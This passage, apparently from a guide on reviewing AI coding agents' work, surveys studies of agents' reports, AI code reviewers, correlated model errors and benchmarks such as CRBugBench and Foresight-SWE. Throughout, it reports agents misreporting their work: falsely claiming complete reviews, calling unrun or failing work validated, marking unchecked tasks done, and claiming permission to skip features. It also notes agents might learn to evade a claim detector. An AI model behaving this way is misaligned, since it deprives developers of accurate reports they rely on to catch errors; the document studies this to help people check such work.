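Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Skipped files probably explain much of this gap, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 1.8% otherwise. They may not explain all of it, because the tasks differed in difficulty and in how often agents overclaimed. Agents that told users their review was incomplete missed the most, partly because these admissions were more common in a task about mathematical proofs, where the defects were harder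 to find.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday work. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler sets of files hadn't reliably produced the behaviour. The agents were also reviewing files instead of writing code, so the results apply most directly to claims such as "I checked every place that calculates refunds", which the shop's developer might well accept without looking.

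### What an admission is worth

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. They compared 61 final reports with the coding agents' recorded actions, delivered files and the feedback they had received. These records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that acknowledged partial work or failure.

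One of the nine came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which reported that its program produced the required output for both practice cases, although it had never run the final version. Qwen3.6 said that a web-research agent was complete and validated, and that all its citations worked. One round earlier, both practice cases had scored 5 out of 100 and, according to the feedback, no citations had matched.

If the nine contradicted reports had been spread at random among the 61, the chance of none falling among the 21 admissions would have been about 1.6%, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be pure luck. But the same few models wrote all the reports, and with only 21 admissions, the true rate of contradiction among them could still be as high as about 13%. Part of the difference also comes from how much the agent claims, since saying that one step is unfinished is a narrower claim than saying that the whole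 task is complete.

When an agent admits a problem, a developer can treat that much like a failing test and send the work back without checking whether the admission is true. A claim of completion still needs checking, even if nothing in the records contradicts it. Wang, Qian and colleagues did not count a report as contradicted just because the finished agent failed their hidden test cases. The 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on those cases, and 20 scored zero.

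Admissions may not stay this informative. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training that rewards convincing reports may penalise agents for disclosing gaps, though they did not test this. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims could encourage agents to leave out real progress. If every report ended with a warning that some work might be incomplete, developers would learn nothing from the warning.

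### Comparing the description with the diff

A developer can check a description against the diff without running anything. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) automated a rough version of this check for 23,247 agent pull requests. They scored each pull request on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the types of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fit the type of task. Only 1.7% scored badly.

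However, the method found only 55% of the clearly misaligned descriptions in a sample that the researchers labelled by hand. It also checks something much narrower than Yang and colleagues did, which probably explains most of the difference between 1.7% and 37%. The database report would probably have scored well, because it described changes that were in the diff. When the researchers classified 432 partly or fully misaligned descriptions, the most common problem, at 45.4%, was a change that the agent claimed but had not made.

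Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests that scored badly and 80.0% of the others. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches, but over half of the badly scoring pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, and projects merged only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and labels such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). Projects may therefore have rejected many of these pull requests simply because they were unfinished.

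Close agreement between texts can be misleading too. Pham and Ghaleb found that agents' pull request descriptions resembled their commit messages almost as closely as people's did, with median similarity scores of 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. But an agent usually writes both texts, so their agreement is no evidence that either fits the code. The researchers also compared commit messages with ones another model generated from the diffs, and agents scored slightly higher than people, at 0.72 against 0.68. Similar wording still doesn't guarantee accuracy, because "refunds use the price paid" and "refunds use the list price" are nearly the same sentence but describe different behavior.

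### Whether explanations help people find errors

Even a true explanation helps only if it leads the reader to notice mistakes. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers. Each saw short functions, descriptions of what the functions should do, and assertions written by an AI model, and had to decide whether each assertion was right. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. Some assertions came with an explanatory comment, which could be exact, too strict, incomplete or wrong.

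The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases. Since they accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions, their approval multiplied the odds that an assertion was correct by only about 1.4 (0.739 ÷ 0.51). For a function that returned the items two lists have in common, the incorrect assertion failed when a list contained the same item twice, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it rejected it.

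Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they described the assertion exactly. Incomplete comments lowered accuracy compared with exact ones, and they raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 compared with no comment. This is worrying for work reports, which have to leave things out. Programmers who wrongly accepted an assertion also spent less time on it than those who caught the error, an average of 97 seconds compared with 123.

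An older experiment had a better result. In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023), developers judged bug fixes with and without explanations from a tool that forms and tests hypotheses about a bug. With explanations, they took about the same time and were more accurate on five of the six real-world bugs, including two for which the proposed fix was wrong. Across all 12 problems, accuracy rose on seven and fell on two. The explanations may have helped because they included the results of experiments on running code, whereas the comments in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment only described the assertion. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

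In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants decided whether to accept code changes after seeing an AI system's recommendation. They trusted the system most when its explanations were most detailed, but followed its recommendation most often when the explanations were moderately detailed. The experiment did not test whether explanations helped them spot bad recommendations.

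An experiment also suggests that a quick look can miss serious problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a defect that the available checks didn't detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, people described skimming summaries as a sign that they were paying less attention, and several had noticed such a lapse only after something went wrong.

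People therefore notice visible problems, which may not be the serious ones. The shop's overpaid refunds cost money every night without producing an error message. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of 201 developers said they found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

### Attaching evidence to each claim

Agents' reports would be easier to check if each important claim came with its evidence. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent should state which version of the code it is describing, the conditions under which it checked that code, where the check is recorded, and what it has not verified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin against a mock of its host program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A better report would have given the result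 of the isolated test and said that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

The shop's agent could likewise have reported that the refund page returned €60 for €80 shoes bought at 25% off. It could not have listed the nightly program as unchecked, because it didn't know that the program calculated refunds. But a developer who read a result for the refund page specifically, instead of "refunds now use the price paid", would have been more likely to remember the nightly program's calculation.

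Agents often have no evidence to attach to their summaries. *Soei* (2026) examined records of agents in everyday use and found that, of the to-do items agents marked as completed after an edit, 57.8% had no check in between. Those items may still be complete, but the agents had not confirmed it. Developers don't always keep records that would show whether the work was done, either. Only 20% of respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they logged or audited agents' actions.

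An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from genuine evidence. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent filtered a code-checking tool's output down to a line saying that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but the line showed only that the tool had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Gao (2026) found in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* that agents could report the facts correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. In another experiment in the paper, all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts. A developer therefore has to check both the evidence and what the agent concluded from it.

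### Checking claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare the claims in a report with the agent's earlier actions. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports and compared it with the same model given only an instruction to find unfaithful claims.

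They scored both methods with macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, with recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the method flags. Macro-F1 is the average of that score and the equivalent score for faithful claims. FaithDetector achieved 93.06% and the simple request 80.42%. The average looks a little better than the detector's performance on unfaithful claims alone, where its F1 was 88.91%. The published rates correspond to these counts:

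| Claims, as labelled by the researchers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 484 unfaithful | 421 | 63 |
| 1,872 faithful | 42 | 1,830 |

A flag therefore multiplied the odds that a claim was unfaithful by about 39, and only 3.3% of the unflagged claims were unfaithful. The 63 missed claims were in at most 63 of the 409 reports, or 15%. The simple request missed 195 claims and raised 78 false alarms. A developer with limited time would do much better checking the claims FaithDetector flags than skimming the whole report.

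The researchers labeled claims using the same records as the detector, so both may have made the same mistakes. They also excluded claims they could not settle from the records. A harder problem is that a faithful report can describe a bad change. If the shop's agent had written only that it had changed the refund page and that all tests passed, there would have been no reason for FaithDetector to flag either claim, and the nightly refunds would still have been wrong. Yang and colleagues also caution that agents trained to satisfy an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

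### Review material that suits the task

Developers could skim more safely if agents gave them better material to review. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest that agents should produce review material suited to the task and the reader. For a program that processes data, this might be a summary of the main steps, including how it handles missing values. For a web page, it might be a preview that lets the developer judge the design at a glance.

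For the shop's refunds, a small table would be enough:

| Order | Customer paid | Refund from the refund page | Refund from the nightly program |
|---|---|---|---|
| €80 shoes at full price | €80 | €80 | €80 |
| €80 shoes at 25% off | €60 | €60 | €80 |

The shop's owner could find the error in a few seconds without reading any code, but only if the amounts come from running the program. If the agent filled in the table from its own understanding, it would probably put €60 in the last column or leave the column out. Similarly, a screenshot of the running page shows what the program did, while a diagram the agent draws from memory may repeat its misunderstanding.

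A table can also mislead if whoever chooses its rows and columns leaves something out. One that covered only the refund page would have looked perfect. The developer can reduce this risk by asking for a list of every part of the program that pays out refunds and checking it with an ordinary code search. Wang, Yang and colleagues present their suggestion as a direction for research and leave open how much of this material people can take in before their judgement suffers.

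## Trusting the agent in unfamiliar code and asking a second agent

Developers who barely know a programming language, like the interviewee who shipped a feature in Go, can miss a mistake that a fluent colleague would see at once. The less developers can judge the code themselves, the more they have to defer to the agent, or to a second agent that reviews its work.

Suppose the online shop's developer knows Python but not JavaScript. The developer asks an agent to show the three-for-two sock discount on the web page, and the agent finds the free pair with `prices.sort()[0]`, which sorts the prices and takes the first. That looks right to a Python programmer, but JavaScript sorts numbers as text by default, so 10 comes before 9, just as "ba" comes before "c". For socks at €9, €10 and €12, the page makes the €10 pair free instead of the €9 one. A test with socks at €4, €5 and €6 still passes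 because single-digit prices end up in the same order either way.

### Reasonable deference and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of using one's own judgement, even when there is good reason to doubt the output. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives an example in which an agent links a small change to the wrong bug report. The developer approves the link because it looks authoritative, and other agents then use it to write a misleading summary and pick reviewers with the wrong expertise.

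Deferring to an agent isn't always bias, because the agent may know more than the developer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* points out that people can also go wrong by failing to use automation that deserves their trust. Suppose an agent gets 850 of 1,000 JavaScript changes right, and a developer who barely knows the language feels uneasy about 170 of the correct changes (20%) and about 38 of the wrong ones (25%). Of the changes that make this developer uneasy, 82% are correct, so overruling the agent on a hunch would usually be a mistake.

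A fluent developer might object to 5% of the correct changes and 70% of the wrong ones, or about 43 correct changes and 105 wrong ones. Since 71% of these objections are justified, a developer who drops them because the agent is usually right is showing automation bias. The recorded approval doesn't show whether the developer deferred for this reason or a better one.

Even when deferring to the agent is reasonable, that doesn't make the code good enough to ship, since 150 of the 1,000 changes are still wrong. The shop's developer could ask someone who knows JavaScript, or try several baskets on the page and check that the discounts are right.

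### How well people understand code an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand their programs less well when an agent writes them. They had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model.

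The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets that the questions included:

| Question | Correct, agent users | Correct, chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
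| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would have scored 50% on the second question, so the agent users hardly recognised their own code. But the groups scored almost the same on the last question, which is probably the closest to what a reviewer does. The researchers suggest that the question may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. The experiment shows that people know agent-written code less well, but it doesn't measure how many errors they miss.

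The students next had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' statistical model, starting from better code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, but understanding it less lowered them by about 20. The researchers didn't vary understanding directly, so these estimates are less certain than the overall result.

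Among the agent users, the seven students who accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through by sending the next prompt. These numbers are small, and the students who went file by file already knew more about web development. More knowledgeable students understood their code better whether or not they used the agent, but with the agent they didn't build better websites than novices, so a working page is poor evidence that its developer could judge the code.

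In a randomised trial by Anthropic, software developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well afterwards and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who learned it without AI. They were not significantly faster on average. Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, gave 24 developers tasks in an unfamiliar codebase. Tasks took 61.7% less time on average with GitHub Copilot's agent than with an assistant that only answered questions. The code was not significantly more correct, and the developers moved from working with the tool to passively supervising it.

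### When two agents agree

A developer who can't judge an agent's answer can ask a second agent, like the engineering manager who compares two agents' answers. Agreement between the agents is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). In general, if each reviewer misses a share m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

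m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m at 0.4, this gives 28% when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 1, the reviewers always miss the same errors, so the second reviewer catches nothing new and the share stays at 40%.

Two models can share an error because the same fact is missing from their training data, because a mistake is common in that data, or because both take the obvious reading of an unclear request. People share errors too. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recalls an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found in 1986 that programs written separately from one specification often failed on the same inputs.

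*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reports that this happened about 60% of the time on one set of questions. If each question had three wrong options, the models would match about 33% of the time by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

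Asking many models doesn't necessarily solve it either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models are more likely to agree on multiple-choice questions than in open-ended programming, because there are fewer ways to be wrong. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* found that, despite shared failures, combining several agent-written versions was more reliable on average than using one. Agreement between agents is therefore some evidence that they are right, but weaker evidence than agreement between sources that err independently.

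### Bugs that several models missed

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted a bug in each of several short Python functions to test which bugs AI reviewers overlook. The reviewers checked each function five times without seeing a specification. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule. Claude found all five bugs in every run. A model would probably also notice the shop's sorting bug, which is just as well known.

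The second experiment used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as insurance or aviation maintenance. At first, the functions' descriptions stated the conventions, so the reviewer could simply compare the description with the code. Zietsman then reran the experiment with neutral descriptions. Claude still found three bugs in every run, in some cases helped by clues in the code. It found a fourth, about share dilution, in four runs out of five. It never found the fifth, a wrong method for estimating interest rates between known points. In all five runs, Claude flagged that the data might not be sorted and declared the method correct.

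For the third experiment, Zietsman used four reviewing tools and five new functions:

| What the function handles | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
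| Electricity bills | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

Claude and Codex come from different companies but found and missed the same bugs, so using both would have caught no more bugs than using either one. Adding Gemini would have caught the fuel bug, which swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed that bug and wrote in every run that the swapped figures were the official rule.

Automated checks written from the correct rules caught every bug in all three experiments, but the comparison is unfair because whoever wrote the checks knew where the bugs were. The samples are also tiny, and five runs of one model on one function are closer to one observation than to five. Two of the four tools also used Anthropic models. The experiments can show that such blind spots exist, but not how common they are in ordinary code.

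### What an AI reviewer's approval is worth

Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review one another's work on a much larger scale. For each model, they took 109 wrong implementations and paired each with a correct one by the same model for the same request. Every reviewer could write and run tests, and judged all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one.

Seven of the reviewers approved between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, approved 40% to 55% of it but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The OpenAI models approved 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct ones, so they seem to have been biased towards their own code whether or not it was correct.

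Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, got better results with 90 patches that agents wrote for Django. All 90 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because those patches failed stricter tests. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort. They had the issue text and could run code. They approved between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones.

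Likelihood ratios put the two sets of results on one scale:

| Reviewer | Wrong code approved | Correct code rejected | Approval multiplies the odds of correct code by | Rejection multiplies the odds of wrong code by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Cuadron and Gupta | 77% | 8% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Cuadron and Gupta | 40% | 58% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, Shen and colleagues | 45% | 6% | 2.1 | 9.5 |

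An objection from Claude Opus 5.5 was therefore much more informative than its approval, just as a failing test is more informative than a passing one. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, rejecting every patch that Opus objected to at high effort would lower the share of wrong patches from 16.7% to 8.8%. That is a useful improvement for about 12 cents a review, but many wrong patches would still get through.

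The same model did much worse in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, probably because the code and the errors were different. Django is also very well known. Opus, given only the issue text, could reproduce 67% of the lines in the official fixes that weren't already in that text. Remembering the fix didn't obviously help. Opus approved 71% of wrong patches when its reasoning drew on such a memory and 46% otherwise, though the patches in the first group may have been harder to judge. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require what the stricter test checks, so some approvals may have been right. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose product runs an AI review before code moves on.

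### Reviewing changes with known bugs

The best evidence on bugs from everyday development comes from CRBugBench, a benchmark presented in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,800 tasks are drawn from project histories, and each is a real change containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In the open-source tasks, human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were found later. The agent reviews each change without being told that it contains a bug, and succeeds if one of its five most serious comments identifies the bug.

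On open-source code, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs, but that share reflects how the researchers chose the tasks, so it isn't fair to compare it with the agent's score. Together, people and the agent would have caught 82.1% (half of the bugs, plus 64.2% of the other half).

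Results fell by as much as 25.5% on private code from a large company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and reviewers needed to know more about the project. When reviewing code, six large models from Anthropic and OpenAI opened the faulty file in 95.6% of their runs but diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. Across all ten models tested, agents spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only 8% of them.

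CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every change in it contains a bug. Its results therefore show that agents can produce good lists of suspected problems, but not how likely a change is to be free of bugs when an agent reports none.

A good AI review doesn't necessarily help the person reading it, either. The CRBugBench paper cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with AI-written reviews to help them. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. The AI reviews had drawn their attention to other parts of the code.

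### Weaker reviewers for stronger agents

Using a cheaper model to review a more capable one would save money if the cheaper model reviewed well enough. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* on 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix issues in Python projects. Of these, 101 were defective, and most of those were missing something. For example, one patch was supposed to make Django accept only `True` or `False` for a certain setting. It checked whether the value was `in (True, False)`, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepted 1.

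Six older or smaller models reviewed the attempts and did badly when given only the diff or the agent's full record. When the researchers organised the evidence and listed possible gaps, the reviewers caught more defects but also rejected more good patches. GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defects and rejected 62% of the acceptable patches. With the official test results, GPT-4.1 and one other model judged all 122 attempts in the final comparison correctly, and even the smallest reviewer caught 98% of the defects without rejecting an acceptable patch.

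Developers of new features don't have official tests, so Guo and colleagues also built a system that works without them. It looks for errors that the patch caused, generates a test that must fail on the old code, and passes unresolved cases to the smallest reviewer, which can decline to decide. The system caught 76% of GPT-5.4's defects but rejected 66% of its acceptable patches. The figures for patches by Gemini were 80% and 67%. For GPT-5.4, the published rates correspond to these counts:

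| Patches | Rejected | Accepted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 defective | 68 | 15 | 6 |
| 32 acceptable | 21 | 4 | 7 |

A rejection multiplied the odds of a defect by only about 1.2 (0.76 ÷ 0.66). Of the 19 patches the system accepted, only four were good, a slightly smaller share than among all the patches. The numbers are small, but a developer who merged whatever this system accepted would have gained nothing from its review. The weaker models could use decisive evidence when they had it, but that evidence was difficult to produce.

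### Making a second opinion more independent

Using a different model sometimes helps. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude had produced. Two fresh sessions of the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh session and one review by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Song also reports that none of the same-model records include the model's original output, which makes the same-model baseline less reliable. In CRBugBench, combining three reviews from different models found slightly fewer bugs than combining three from one model.

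A specification gives the reviewer something to compare the code with. No reviewer, however different from the author, can tell from the code alone that the shop excludes sale items from its sock offer, but one given the shop's terms could check. The specification has to contain the relevant rule, and the reviewer may still misread it the same way the author did. In Song's experiment, the two weaker outside models scored slightly higher when the original request was withheld, but Song did not test whether the difference was significant.

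Running the code can settle a question that both agents would otherwise answer from the same assumption. One run with socks at €9, €10 and €12 would expose the sorting bug to a reviewer that didn't know about it. In one CRBugBench task, Claude Opus 5 installed the necessary development tools and showed that a required file was missing from the finished program. But Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers ran their own tests in 94% to 98% of reviews and still approved most of the wrong code, or rejected much of the correct code, because few of those tests distinguished the two.

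It also helps to hide the first agent's explanation. In a CRBugBench task from the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what it was supposed to do. For difficult decisions, Ferris and Bonilla's healthcare operator asked models from several companies the same question without showing them each other's answers. Her routine reviews used new sessions of the same model family that had written the code, so the reviewer could still miss the same problems as the model that wrote it.

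A reviewer that edits the code can also introduce errors. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes one that replaced a correct rule with one that failed the hidden tests. Developers can notice such damage more easily if they ask the reviewer for objections before it edits anything and rerun the tests after any edit.

### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace people as the required reviewers of most changes. Human review takes up 10% to 15% of developers' time at large organisations, and changes often wait more than a day for it. It also finds fewer deep errors than people assume. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly improved style and maintainability and shared knowledge. An agent can consult the whole project, including its tests and history, propose a fix, and review with the same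 attention at any hour.

The argument is strongest for code that agents write. If people can't keep up with the volume, they will approve whatever looks plausible and passes its tests, and requiring human approval will then delay changes without providing much assurance. Monperrus would have a separate agent review each change, and call in a person when the agent is unsure or the change is risky, architecturally new or subject to regulation.

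The CRBugBench results support much of this. An agent that finds 64.2% of the bugs that got past human reviewers, for about three dollars a change, is clearly worth using, and the rapid improvement suggests that the figure will rise. People aren't reliable judges either. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, a programmer's approval multiplied the odds that a line was correct by only 1.4. That is between the two results for Claude Opus 5.5, although the tasks were very different.

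Human review is weak, but replacing a required human approval with an agent's means relying on the signal that did worst in these experiments. In CRBugBench, people were also better than agents at catching maintainability problems, while agents were better at catching severe bugs. The benchmark's creators conclude that current agents can work without human review only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

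Monperrus acknowledges that a model may silently approve a defect outside its training, and that models from one family may share blind spots. Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents to agree and training reviewers to admit uncertainty. Zietsman's experiments are small, but they include a counterexample to each remedy. All four tools missed the rule about diagnosis codes in every run, so requiring them to agree would not have stopped the error. Claude was confident in the wrong fuel rule, so uncertainty would not have led it to call in a person.

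## How errors pass several checks at once

A developer rarely relies on one signal. When the online shop's agent hands over a change, the developer has a sensible-looking plan, passing tests, a short diff, a well-written summary and perhaps a second agent's approval. Five good signals are much stronger evidence than one only if they tend to miss different errors.

### Adding a second signal

In the opening calculation, a developer who relied on one signal accepted 686 correct changes and 120 of the agent's 300 wrong ones, so about 15% of the accepted changes were wrong. Suppose the developer also requires a second signal that is just as accurate. If the signals err independently, the developer accepts 96% of the correct changes (672) and 16% of the wrong ones (48), so about 7% of the accepted changes are wrong. If the second signal only repeats the first, the developer accepts the same 806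 changes, and about 15% are still wrong.

Real signals probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 60 of the 300 wrong changes rest on a misunderstanding that no signal can reveal, so they always pass. The other 240 contain ordinary mistakes, which get past each signal 25% of the time, independently. One signal then still appears for 120 of the wrong changes (60 plus a quarter of 240), exactly as before, but adding signals helps much less:

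| Signals required | Wrong among accepted, if signals err independently | Wrong among accepted, if all signals miss the same 60 errors | Wrong among accepted, if signals repeat each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8.8% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 8.7% | 14.9% |

In the third column, the second signal stops 45 wrong changes, the third stops 11, and the fourth and fifth together stop about four. The first row is the same in every column, so a team can't tell which column applies to it from the accuracy of a single signal.

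A less accurate check can be more useful if it catches different errors. A check that finds half of the 60 misunderstandings and none of the ordinary mistakes would catch only 10% of the wrong changes on its own, compared with 60% for one of the ordinary signals. But if a developer already uses two ordinary signals, this check would catch 30 of the remaining 75 wrong changes, while a third ordinary signal would catch only 11.

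### One misreading behind five good signals

Suppose the shop's owner asks for free delivery on orders over €50. The owner means the total after any discount, but the agent takes it to mean the total of the list prices.

The agent's plan is to add up the prices in the basket, remove the delivery charge if the total is over €50, and show the customer a message. The owner reads "prices" as discounted prices and approves. The agent then writes two tests, one checking that delivery is charged on a €49 basket and the other that it's free on a €51 basket. Neither includes a discount code, because the agent wasn't thinking about discounts. The older tests pass too, since the shop has never had a delivery rule that depended on price.

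The diff is nine lines long and changes one file, partly because the agent left out the customer's discount. The summary reads, "Orders over €50 now ship free. All tests pass." This repeats the owner's request almost word for word. A second agent compares the request with the diff, finds the same €50 in both, and approves the change.

A customer with €60 shoes and a 25% discount code then pays €45 and gets free delivery. The program produces no error message, and the customer has no reason to complain. All five signals were good, but the plan, tests, diff and summary came from one reading of the request, and the second agent read it the same way. The developer could have exposed the error by asking the owner whether such an order should get free delivery, because the answer wouldn't have depended on the agent's reading.

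### Programs that passed their tests and audits

Errors got through a much more careful process in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026). The researchers, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had agents write new C versions of ten standard Linux programs from the programs' documentation, without access to the original code. The main agents used Claude Opus 4.8.

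The work had five stages. Agents first turned the documentation into a checklist of features and a set of tests, along with any publicly available tests. They then designed the program, and a separate critic agent reviewed the design. In the third stage, agents wrote the code one checklist item at a time and ran the tests as they went. A fresh agent then audited the program against the documentation, and another looked for security flaws. Both sent the program back for repairs and further audits. A person settled questions that the documentation left open.

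The new version of `less`, a program that displays text one screen at a time, accepted 11 command-line options and then ignored them. The error went undetected through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The design correctly included the kind of scrolling that several options needed, but the agents never built it. Agents also reported partly written features as complete, and claimed they had permission to skip others when nobody had given it.

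The new version of `make`, a program that follows a project's instructions for building its software, had bigger gaps. It passed all the tests the agents had generated and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages with it. Repairing it took about another week. These builds added a check that didn't depend on the agents' choice of tests.

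Independent tests can also miss an error that an agent's own checks missed. In the text-search program `grep`, a missing option got past four audits, the agents' tests and the original project's tests before a later audit found it.

### Defects that surfaced months later

Some errors pass every check because they involve a situation that nobody thought about. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called Foresight-SWE, with 212 such errors from 35 open-source projects. Each example consists of a pull request that introduced a defect and a later one that repaired it. The median time between them was 88 days.

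In one case, a contributor to the testing tool pytest changed how it recognises a virtual environment, a folder that holds a project's own copies of the packages it uses. The new code looked for a marker file that Python normally creates there. Environments made with conda, another widely used tool, didn't have that file, so pytest collected test files from installed packages as if they belonged to the user's project. The change had passed its tests and a review. The problem was discovered 23 days after the merge and repaired two days later.

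Patel and colleagues gave agents each project as it stood before the first pull request, along with a description of the original task and no hint of the later defect. They ran the tests for the original task and the tests that came with the later repair. Across eleven models, agents solved the original task in 60.7% of cases, but both solved it and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. About three-quarters of the patches that passed the original tests therefore did not fully avoid the defect. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5% of cases.

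The researchers also gave five of the models a description of the defect and asked them to repair it. They succeeded in 91.2% of cases, but had solved the original task and avoided the defect in only 19.9%. The repairs were easier, with a median of 15 changed lines compared with 99 for the original change, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the agents could write most of the repairs once they were told about the problem. In one case, a library read a list of values twice from a source that could supply them only once. Storing the values would have fixed this with one changed line, but all eleven models missed it.

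The benchmark contains only changes in which the original developers introduced a defect, so these results don't mean that three-quarters of agents' passing patches are faulty in ordinary work. The developers would score zero on it, and the agents did better. Even so, the agents usually missed the problems that the developers had missed, so a human reviewer and an agent may miss more of the same problems than a developer would hope.

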